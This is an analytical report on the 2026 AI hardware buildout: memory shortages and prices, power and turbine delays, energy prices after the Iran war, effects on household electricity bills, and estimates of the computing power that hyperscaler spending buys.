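An accelerator processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM chips, beside it. Micron has estimated that its HBM3E generation needs about three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data. HBM uses more wafer because its chips need extra room for vertical connections and one faulty layer can ruin a stack.

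If a factory that processes 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM switches ten of them to high-bandwidth memory, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%. Those ten wafers yield only a third as many bits as before, so the factory's total output in bits falls by almost 7%, even though it still processes 100 wafers.

High-bandwidth memory explains only part of the shortage. Its revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary DRAM grew faster, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint linked the growth in ordinary memory to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use CPUs more heavily. Cloud companies used to install four GPUs for every CPU in their AI systems, and now install about two. Each CPU also needs more memory. Those in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems have 1.5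 terabytes each, about three times as much as in the previous generation.

Memory makers responded by reserving more of their output for servers. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reported that American cloud companies were already locking in supply in January and that other buyers had to accept higher prices. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5, the current standard type of server memory, would be more profitable in 2026 than HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory.

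That shift hurt SK Hynix, which sells proportionally more high-bandwidth memory than its two main rivals. Prices for that memory fell in 2026 as HBM3E became cheaper and its successor, HBM4, arrived late, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell to 24.9% in the second quarter, then recovered in the third.

| DRAM revenue in 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Share in the third quarter |
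|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 28.7% |
| Micron | 21.8 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 20.6% |
| Whole industry | 97.0 | 154.7 | 192.6 | 100% |

These TrendForce figures exclude flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. SK Hynix's total revenue in the third quarter was a record $78.3 billion (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The largest maker outside the big three is China's CXMT, which doubled its revenue in the second quarter to $14.6 billion (Evertiq, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, 2026).

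Memory makers could not raise output quickly because a new factory needs a cleanroom, a large space with almost no dust, which takes years to build and equip. According to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), makers would rely in 2026 mainly on newer production processes that fit more bits on each wafer, and would process only slightly more wafers. Counterpoint reported that third-quarter revenue was nearly five times as high as a year earlier, while the number of bits sold had grown by only about 4%. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price per bit rose to about four and a half times its earlier level.

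### Contract prices through 2026

Large buyers usually pay contract prices, which they negotiate with memory makers one quarter at a time. TrendForce tracks these prices for DRAM and flash. Only the first two DRAM figures in the table are final results, and they come from Evertiq (2026) and TrendForce's report on the first quarter. The rest are forecasts or estimates, including those in I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

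| Quarter | Change in ordinary DRAM prices from the previous quarter | Change in flash prices |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | – |
| January–March 2026 | +93–98% | +55–60% |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% |

Together, the changes in 2026 would make ordinary DRAM about four times as expensive at the end of the year as it was at the end of 2025.

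TrendForce underestimated the early increases in DRAM prices. In October 2025 it expected prices to rise 18–23% that quarter, less than half the actual rise. At the start of January it forecast a 55–60% rise for the first quarter. On 2 February, two days before Alphabet announced its spending plan, it raised that forecast to 90–95% (TrendForce, 2026), which was still slightly too low.

TrendForce expects DRAM price rises to slow further in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The firm forecasts increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and no more than 5% in each of the last two. At the midpoints of these forecasts, the average price in 2027 would still be about 45% higher than in 2026, because 2027 would begin at the high prices reached only at the end of 2026.

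TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory will account for 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. Both shares look high. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 would go to everything except memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on everything else. Their combined spending on accelerators, buildings and power equipment would therefore fall by 9%, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's growing orders.

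The estimate for 2026 doesn't fit well with Microsoft's guidance either. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of a $190 billion plan to higher component prices. If memory made up 47% of that plan and its price had doubled, the increase would account for about $45 billion. Microsoft may have secured some of its memory at earlier prices, but that would also lower memory's share of its spending.

### PCs and phones

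PC and phone makers compete with cloud companies for memory from the same factories but cannot pass on higher costs as easily. In February TrendForce expected PC memory prices to at least double in the first quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) forecast a second-quarter rise of at least 70–75% for LPDDR4X, a type of phone memory.

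Higher memory prices affected shoppers later, as manufacturers used up memory they had bought more cheaply. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast that notebook prices would rise across all models and that phone makers would raise prices too, which would reduce their sales. By October, PC brands were putting smaller drives in mainstream models to save money. Phone makers had run out of cheap memory and were cutting production, according to 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026).

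Weaker sales of phones and PCs did little to end the memory shortage in 2026, because memory makers were moving capacity from consumer products to servers at the same time. TrendForce warned that the supply of PC memory could shrink in 2027, so PC makers kept buying in advance, which also helped keep prices up.

### Old gluts and new contracts

Memory makers have reason to fear building too much. Most of a factory's costs come before it sells any chips, and closing it does not recover that investment, so the owner will usually keep it running even when prices are poor. If several makers expand during a shortage, their new supply can arrive together and push prices down sharply. In 2023, after the pandemic boom in electronics ended, Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won (more than $11 billion), and Micron lost $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023.

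Building cautiously is also profitable for memory makers while demand is strong, and some buyers suspect collusion. Saleem (2026) argued in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* that SK Hynix's slow expansion to 2028 could help the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over alleged DRAM price-fixing. But each maker could have decided independently to build slowly after the losses of 2023, so slow construction alone is weak evidence of collusion.

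Long-term contracts make it less risky for memory makers to expand. In July, Samsung was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). By October, SK Hynix had sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026).

Some of these agreements keep the price within a range. Suppose a cloud company promises to buy a fixed amount of memory each year at $8 to $12 a unit. If the market price rises to $15, the buyer pays $12. If it falls to $5, the buyer still pays $8, which gives the maker the income it counted on when it built the factory. With a prepayment, the buyer also pays part of the price before delivery. The maker can spend that money on construction, and the buyer may lose it if it backs out.

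In late 2026, contracts with price ceilings covered nearly half of the memory being purchased, which was one reason TrendForce expected smaller price rises in the fourth quarter. Buyers without such contracts are more exposed. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cited industry sources who expected the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters, whereas TrendForce expected total shipments to grow. Han's sources may have meant the memory left over for customers without long-term agreements, since an industry-wide fall of that size would be hard to reconcile with makers' efforts to expand.

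Nvidia has taken on similar risks. Its purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The new total equals more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate. These commitments let TSMC and the memory makers invest with more confidence, but if the hyperscalers cut their orders, Nvidia may have to pay for chips and memory that it cannot sell.

### When supply may catch up

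Counterpoint expects most of the important new factories to start production only in 2028. But Micron has agreed to buy a factory in Taiwan that should add to DRAM supply in 2027, according to a report title in TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). Counterpoint thinks prices will stabilise around the middle of 2027 but stay high. Neither it nor TrendForce forecasts a fall that year.

The memory makers expect a longer shortage. Samsung said in July that it would get worse in 2027 and last through 2028. SK Hynix expected it to peak in 2027 but continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). The makers know their customers' orders and their own construction schedules better than outsiders do. But they also benefit when customers believe them, because a buyer who expects years of scarcity is more likely to sign a long contract at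 a high price.

Some investors doubted these forecasts, and a rally in memory shares stalled in July as they considered whether the building boom would end in oversupply. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) both discussed this risk.

Some of the demand for memory in 2026 came from buyers stockpiling it. TrendForce found that American cloud companies' DRAM inventories grew in the second quarter because a shortage of CPUs was delaying server assembly. The companies kept buying because they expected server memory to be scarce in 2027. They will be able to use those inventories when they get more CPUs, but once they feel they have enough, they could buy less memory than they install. If that happened just as the new factories opened in 2028, prices could fall even while data centres were still expanding.

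## Electricity supply and energy prices

Under the 2026 plans, the companies may have to wait for power for their data centres or pay more for it than expected. A delay can do much more damage than a higher price, because a year's electricity costs only about a tenth as much as a year's depreciation on the chips and buildings that use it.

### Why power arrives late

Before a utility connects a large data centre, it must study the effect on the grid, and it often has to build a substation or a new line. Projects queue for both the studies and the construction. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, says that a data centre takes one to three years to build and the necessary grid infrastructure takes five to 15. In 2025, large transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site, commonly took two to three years to arrive.

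A company can own chips that it lacks the electricity to run. Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to eNCA's *The AI revolution has a power problem*. In Santa Clara, California, two new data centres stood empty in November 2025 because the city's utility could not yet supply them, Bloomberg reported. Local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment also delay projects, according to Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026), which cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50–60% of planned data centre capacity will come online.

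The wait for power depends heavily on location. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a model of the Texas grid to simulate adding 5 gigawatts of demand at each of six places without building anything new. Around Houston and Austin, the shortfall in electricity delivered was at most 140 gigawatt-hours over a six-month season. At Childress, in the north of the state, it was 18,700 gigawatt-hours, or about 85% of what the new data centres would use at full load.

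### On-site gas and the turbine queue

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building a gas power plant beside the data centre, but they then have to wait for turbines. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reported in May that natural gas deals were multiplying.

In July, GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its orders and reservations had reached 122 gigawatts by the end of September, and the company expected at least 130 by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). It aims to produce 20 gigawatts a year from the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). If output rises steadily between those dates, the 122 gigawatts will take until about the middle of 2031 to build.

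GE Vernova's competitors also have long queues for turbines. Jaffe (2026) reported backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 gigawatts of large turbines at Mitsubishi. Data centres account for only part of the turbine demand, since GE Vernova's recent customers included buyers in Brazil and Qatar. More than half of GE Vernova's July total was reservations rather than firm orders, so its queue could shorten if customers drop their plans.

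Alphabet bought the power plant developer Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt, completing the purchase on 10 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026). Intersect builds data centres and power plants together, which should let both open sooner. Its shareholders kept its grid-connected power business and turned it into a separate company, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition*. Alphabet therefore mainly gained projects and people who know how to build them. Analysts quoted by Good (2026) saw the deal as a significant change in how hyperscalers obtain electricity and construction skills. The purchase price is small compared with Alphabet's spending plan of about $200 billion. The plan doesn't include it because accountants record acquisitions separately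 from purchases of property and equipment.

### What a gigawatt of electricity costs

A data centre that draws one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) for all 8,760 hours of the year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $526 million.

For comparison, Microsoft's accounts imply a cost of roughly $36 billion per gigawatt of new capacity. The company spent $72.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and added about two gigawatts. Two thirds of the spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, which Microsoft depreciates over about six years. The table assumes that the rest went to buildings with the 25-year life Microsoft adopted in July.

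| Yearly cost of one gigawatt ($ million) | Power at $60 | Power at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 526 | 1,051 |
| Depreciation on servers | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| Depreciation on buildings | 486 | 486 |
| Total | 5,062 | 5,587 |

Doubling the power price raises the total cost by only about 10%. The building cost is a rough estimate, because some of Microsoft's spending replaced old servers or paid for sites that will open later. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a higher estimate of $50–60 billion per gigawatt in August 2025. At $55 billion, with the same split and useful lives, doubling the power price would raise the total cost by about 7%.

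If the servers for a one-gigawatt site sit unused while it waits for power, they lose about $78 million in value each week, assuming their value is spread over six years. Less than seven weeks of delay costs as much as a doubling of power prices for a year. A company can avoid some of that loss by postponing its chip purchases or installing the chips elsewhere, but it still gives up the revenue the site would have earned during the delay.

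Amazon added 3.99 gigawatts of capacity in twelve months. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run all of it continuously would cost about $2.1 billion a year, or roughly 1% of the $200 billion Amazon first planned to spend in 2026.

### The Iran war and energy prices

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, a few weeks after the companies announced their plans. Shipping then largely stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. The International Energy Agency called it the most severe disruption to energy markets since the oil crises of the 1970s, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *Stress Test* (2026).

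Oil became much more expensive in 2026. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost a little over $60 a barrel at the start of the year (Middle East Institute, 2026). In February, the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, forecast an average of $58 for the year in its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). By October, it forecast $96. Brent closed at $117.64 on 30 October, its highest close since April (EconoTimes, *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack*, 2026). It then fell to about $93 on 3 December, although attacks on tankers continued. Gulf flows in November were above 80% of their pre-war level, according to Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026).

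The price of American natural gas hardly changed. The EIA expected it to average $3.48 per million British thermal units in 2026, compared with $3.53 in 2025. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals can ship only a limited amount, so a shortage abroad raises prices less in the United States than overseas. High oil prices also encourage drilling, which adds to the gas supply because many oil wells also produce gas. Natural gas generates about 40% of American electricity and oil almost none, so the war had little direct effect on the cost of running an American data centre.

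American households' electricity prices were already rising before the war. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) reported that average retail prices rose 2.5% after inflation in 2025. In May, EIA (2026) predicted that household prices would rise 5% in 2026.

Data centres in countries that import gas are more exposed to gas prices. In Britain, grid electricity prices follow gas prices almost immediately, according to the trade publication Capacity. Operators with fixed-price contracts are protected until those contracts end. The hyperscalers own many sites abroad, but the calculation above suggests that their total costs would rise little even if power prices there doubled.

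Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Swift (2026), in *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test*, that persistently high oil prices could force the four companies to revise their spending in the first two quarters, and that cuts could make share prices fall sharply. None of the four had signalled a cut by the end of March.

The cuts Otto warned of did not happen. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their plans during the year, and Microsoft attributed its reductions to lease accounting and late deliveries, not energy. Oil stayed expensive for most of that time, so this is a fairly strong test of the warning, though the effect could still be delayed.

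### Indirect effects of the war

Higher energy prices can also raise construction costs, because contractors burn diesel and making steel and cement takes a lot of energy. A 10% increase in construction costs would add about $1.2 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt site, but only about $49 million a year to depreciation over 25 years. A 10% rise in server prices would add about $405 million a year to depreciation.

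The more important energy risk to the spending plans is at chip factories. Taiwan and South Korea, where most of these factories are, import nearly all their oil and gas, some of it through the Strait of Hormuz. A power shortage in either place could delay hyperscalers' orders worldwide. No large loss of output was visible by autumn, when Nvidia and the memory makers were reporting record sales.

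Higher energy prices also add to inflation, and central banks may respond by keeping interest rates higher. If a company borrowed the entire $36 billion for a gigawatt, an extra percentage point of interest would cost about $365 million a year, or 70% as much as it would cost if the power price doubled. Companies that pay from their own cash are less exposed to higher rates.

A weaker economy would reduce demand for advertising and cloud services. Otto warned that a 30% jump in energy prices would hurt consumers and companies. But in October the EIA expected the American economy to grow 2.1% in 2026, as fast as in 2025. The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* described AI investment as a counterweight to the war's economic effects, so a cut in that investment could do more damage than usual.

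### Data centres and household bills

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, a fixed cost of $60 per megawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre adds 8.76 million megawatt-hours of sales. If serving it requires $200 million a year of new plants and lines, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to about $43 for everyone. If it requires $700 million a year, the fixed cost rises to about $69.

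Until 2024, data centre growth seems to have lowered residential electricity prices more often than it raised them. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that each 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4%. By that estimate, the growth from 2019 to 2024 reduced the average household's rates by 6%.

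Data centre developers may choose states where power is likely to stay cheap, which would make data centres appear not to raise prices. To address this, the researchers estimated the effect from the differences in data centre building predicted by the length of highway planned for each state in 1947. The method works only if those plans have no other connection with electricity prices, after accounting for each state's population and economic output. The plans also predict data centre building rather weakly, although a statistical test designed for weak predictors still rejected a price increase. Watten works at EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund.

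The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) studied local bills and found no clear effect. One estimate was an increase of $0.35 a month and another was a decrease of $2.00, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. According to research summarised by Latitude Media, much of the recent rise in bills is due to replacing old power lines and to extreme weather.

The best evidence that data centres raise electricity prices comes from PJM, the largest American grid, which serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and its customers bear the cost. According to Capacity, the price reached a record $333.44 per megawatt-day in December 2025, mainly because of data centres. At that price, a household that accounts for two kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $20 a month. *Understanding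 the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, finds many causes of higher rates elsewhere but treats PJM as an exception. The next auction, for 2028/29, secured 6,831 megawatts less than PJM needs for reliability, according to a December article in EconoTimes.

Watten and colleagues used data that end before these record prices took effect, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse their result. Zhou and colleagues' model illustrates this possibility in Texas, where household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour during the summer half of the year if developers built all 371 announced projects, totalling 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. Depending on the weather modelled, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. At 1.64 cents, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay an extra $16.40 a month.

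That forecast may be too high, because developers rarely build everything they announce. At half the announced demand, the part of the increase that comes from wholesale prices falls from 1.12 to 0.71 cents. Gas plants beside the data centres would cut the full increase to 0.92 cents. But that modelled reduction depends on having 26.9 gigawatts of such plants by 2030, and a developer without a reservation may not get a GE Vernova turbine until 2031.

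Political opposition grew despite the mixed evidence. State legislators introduced bills to ban new data centres, and many cities and towns imposed moratoriums. In a survey that Watten and colleagues cite, about 70% of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a response to concern about electricity bills.

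In Zhou and colleagues' model, paying for new power lines would not be enough to protect households. Transmission charges account for only 32% of the increase in household costs. The other 68% comes from higher wholesale prices, which affect the power that every customer buys. Companies would also have to add generation, and they would have to wait for turbines to do so.

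## How much computing power the money buys

At 2026 prices, the four companies' planned spending would buy AI servers with the computing power of roughly 14 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. The plausible range is 9 million to 22 million, and sales estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, suggest a figure near the upper end.

### From dollars to operations per second

Accelerators differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 system as equal to 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as equal to about two thirds of one.

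Companies usually quote the cost of a data centre per gigawatt, but an expensive gigawatt often contains faster chips. A GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the server hall, so a gigawatt can run about 480,000 of them, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Trainium2 chips, at 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. The other two costs in the table are Microsoft's spending per gigawatt in the first half of 2026 and the midpoint of Huang's August 2025 estimate.

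| Basis | Cost per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, with Trainium2 | $32 billion | 640,000 | $50,000 |
| Microsoft, if all the chips were GB200s | $36 billion | 1.2 million | $30,000 |
| Huang's estimate, with GB200s | $55 billion | 1.2 million | $45,000 |

The Microsoft figure is optimistic, because some of its power goes to cooling and to ordinary servers.

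About 90% of the four companies' spending would be for AI if 35% of Amazon's $220 billion went outside its cloud division and all the rest went to AI. The low case assumes 70%, which allows for more spending on offices and ordinary cloud computing. Servers account for 60–67% of the AI spending, a range set by Alphabet's share for servers and Microsoft's share for short-lived assets. The full cost per H100-equivalent runs from $50,000 in the low case to $30,000 in the high case, and servers make up two thirds of it.

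| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending in 2026 | $720 billion | $730 billion | $740 billion |
| AI share | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Server share | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| Spending on AI servers | $302 billion | $380 billion | $446 billion |
| Server cost per H100-equivalent | $33,000 | $27,000 | $20,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 9 million | 14 million | 22 million |
| Number of accelerators, if all were GB200s | 3.6 million | 5.6 million | 8.8 million |
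| Operations per second, on paper | 1.8 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²² |
| Power for the servers | 8 gigawatts | 12 gigawatts | 18 gigawatts |

The largest uncertainty is the cost per H100-equivalent, which changes the result by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the AI share.

The $650 billion planned in February would buy about 12.5 million H100-equivalents in the middle case. The plans have grown since then, but part of the increase covers higher component prices, so computing power grows by less than the difference between 12.5 million and 14 million.

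### The check against Epoch AI's sales estimates

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so sales in 2025 were about 13 million. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million H100-equivalents.

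The four companies probably bought 60–70% of this. Hyperscale customers accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia makes over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and much of the rest comes from Google's and Amazon's own chips. That would be 20–23 million H100-equivalents, at the top of the range in the table.

Google's TPUs help explain why the middle case is too low. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At the middle case's price of $27,000 per H100-equivalent, they would have cost $54 billion. Alphabet's total capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was only $51.4 billion, and about 65% of that went to servers and networking equipment. Unless many of the chips went to other buyers, Google must pay much less than $27,000 per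 H100-equivalent. That is plausible, since a company that designs its own accelerators avoids most of Nvidia's margin.

The high case would need 18 gigawatts of electricity for AI servers alone. Amazon added about 4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and Microsoft was adding capacity at about the same rate in early 2026. If all four companies matched that rate, they would add 16 gigawatts in a year, some of which would go to cooling and ordinary servers. Newer chips that do more work per watt would reduce the shortfall, and many of the servers bought in 2026 will not need power until 2027.

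### Why computing power grows faster than spending

AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so each dollar should buy about 1.3 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025. The four companies also plan to spend about 77% more, so they should buy about 2.3 times as much computing power in total. This is close to Epoch AI's worldwide growth rate of 2.5 times a year. A shift towards the companies' own chips, or a rising AI share of their spending, could explain the difference.

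Higher memory prices offset some of the usual 30% improvement in 2026, when Microsoft found that the same hardware cost more than it had a year earlier.

Total computing power can keep growing even when spending doesn't. Sales of 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would bring the cumulative total to about 53 million. If spending then stayed flat in 2027 and chips improved by 30%, companies would buy another 43 million, and the total would rise by about 80%. (This ignores retired chips.) The world's stock of AI computing power would shrink only if spending fell sharply.

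Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster still. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that it rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold. The difference comes from the chips' memory and the links between chips. To produce each piece of an answer, a chip must read the model and a record of the task so far from memory, so faster memory speeds up the work even if the chip's rated operations per second stay the same. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their computing speed.

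By these estimates, each operation per second of computing capacity could support, on average, about 1.8 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year earlier. A count of H100-equivalents doesn't reflect that improvement. But Li's estimate is of what the chips could do, and a company benefits only if it has installed them and has enough work for them.

### The delay between buying a chip and using it

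Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into use between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, typically after about one quarter. An assembler must build the chip into a server, and the data centre's operator must then install and test it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it had cut that to a few weeks.

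Short delays between sale and use matter when sales grow so fast. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and only 12 million if it was two. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about a third of the computing power sold in 2026 will be sold in the last quarter, and most of that third will start running in 2027. A shortage of electricity can keep chips idle for longer.

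### Who uses the computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get their chips from their parent companies. SpaceXAI, the fifth developer, is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The estimates below, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

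| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That was 38% of the world's working capacity if 16 million were running, or about half if 12 million were.

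The rest had many users. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and assigned about half of it to Google Cloud, whose customers use it for Gemini or their own models. Microsoft serves its own AI assistants and researchers before Azure's customers, as Hood explained in January. In mid-2025, Meta used roughly half of its AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Other users included smaller AI developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and researchers in biology and robotics.

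OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the computing power. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic signed new contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity, and it later agreed to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis.

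This pace cannot last long. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and each year quadruple the capacity they use, while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Quadrupling every year would also require capital spending to more than double annually, from a level already near $1 trillion.

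The split between training and inference is less clear than the split between companies. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve users. The share for research and training was larger in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. For both companies, research and training includes experiments as well as final training runs, and OpenAI's experiments used more computing power than its final runs in 2024.

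### Project Rainier

Amazon built Project Rainier to supply Anthropic with Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the project's main campus, in New Carlisle, held about 700,000 chips at the end of 2025, with the computing power of 470,000 H100s. Amazon's own figure of more than 500,000 chips is consistent with that estimate. The campus provided about 40% of Anthropic's computing power. An industry analyst has linked a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, to the project. If that link is correct, the site would add the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s.

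The campus later grew to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's planned 2026 spending could cover the campus's $35 billion cost about six times, though much of that money will go elsewhere.

New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts would supply about twice as much computing power if the site used GB200s, because Trainium2 performs fewer operations per watt. On the costs in the first table, Trainium2 is not clearly cheaper per operation either. But the $50,000 figure covers a whole site, including buildings that Amazon can reuse for faster chips. Amazon also gained a large customer for its own accelerators and depended less on Nvidia's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic may have used more than half of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025.

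### What this means for frontier training

Until recently, the usual reason given for building ever larger data centres was that each generation of models would need a much larger training run. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Another year of fivefold growth would bring the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

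In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the growth in what models can do to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more from the same computing power. According to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the stages after pretraining, the initial training on text.

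A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about three days at Project Rainier if the chips there reach 40% of their rated speed. At that rate, the site's 470,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, and dividing 10²⁶ by that speed gives 269,000 seconds. Training with more precise 16-bit numbers takes about twice as long.

| Cluster | 8-bit training | 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|
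| 25,000 H100s | 58 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 15 days | 29 days |
| Project Rainier at the end of 2025 | 3 days | 6 days |

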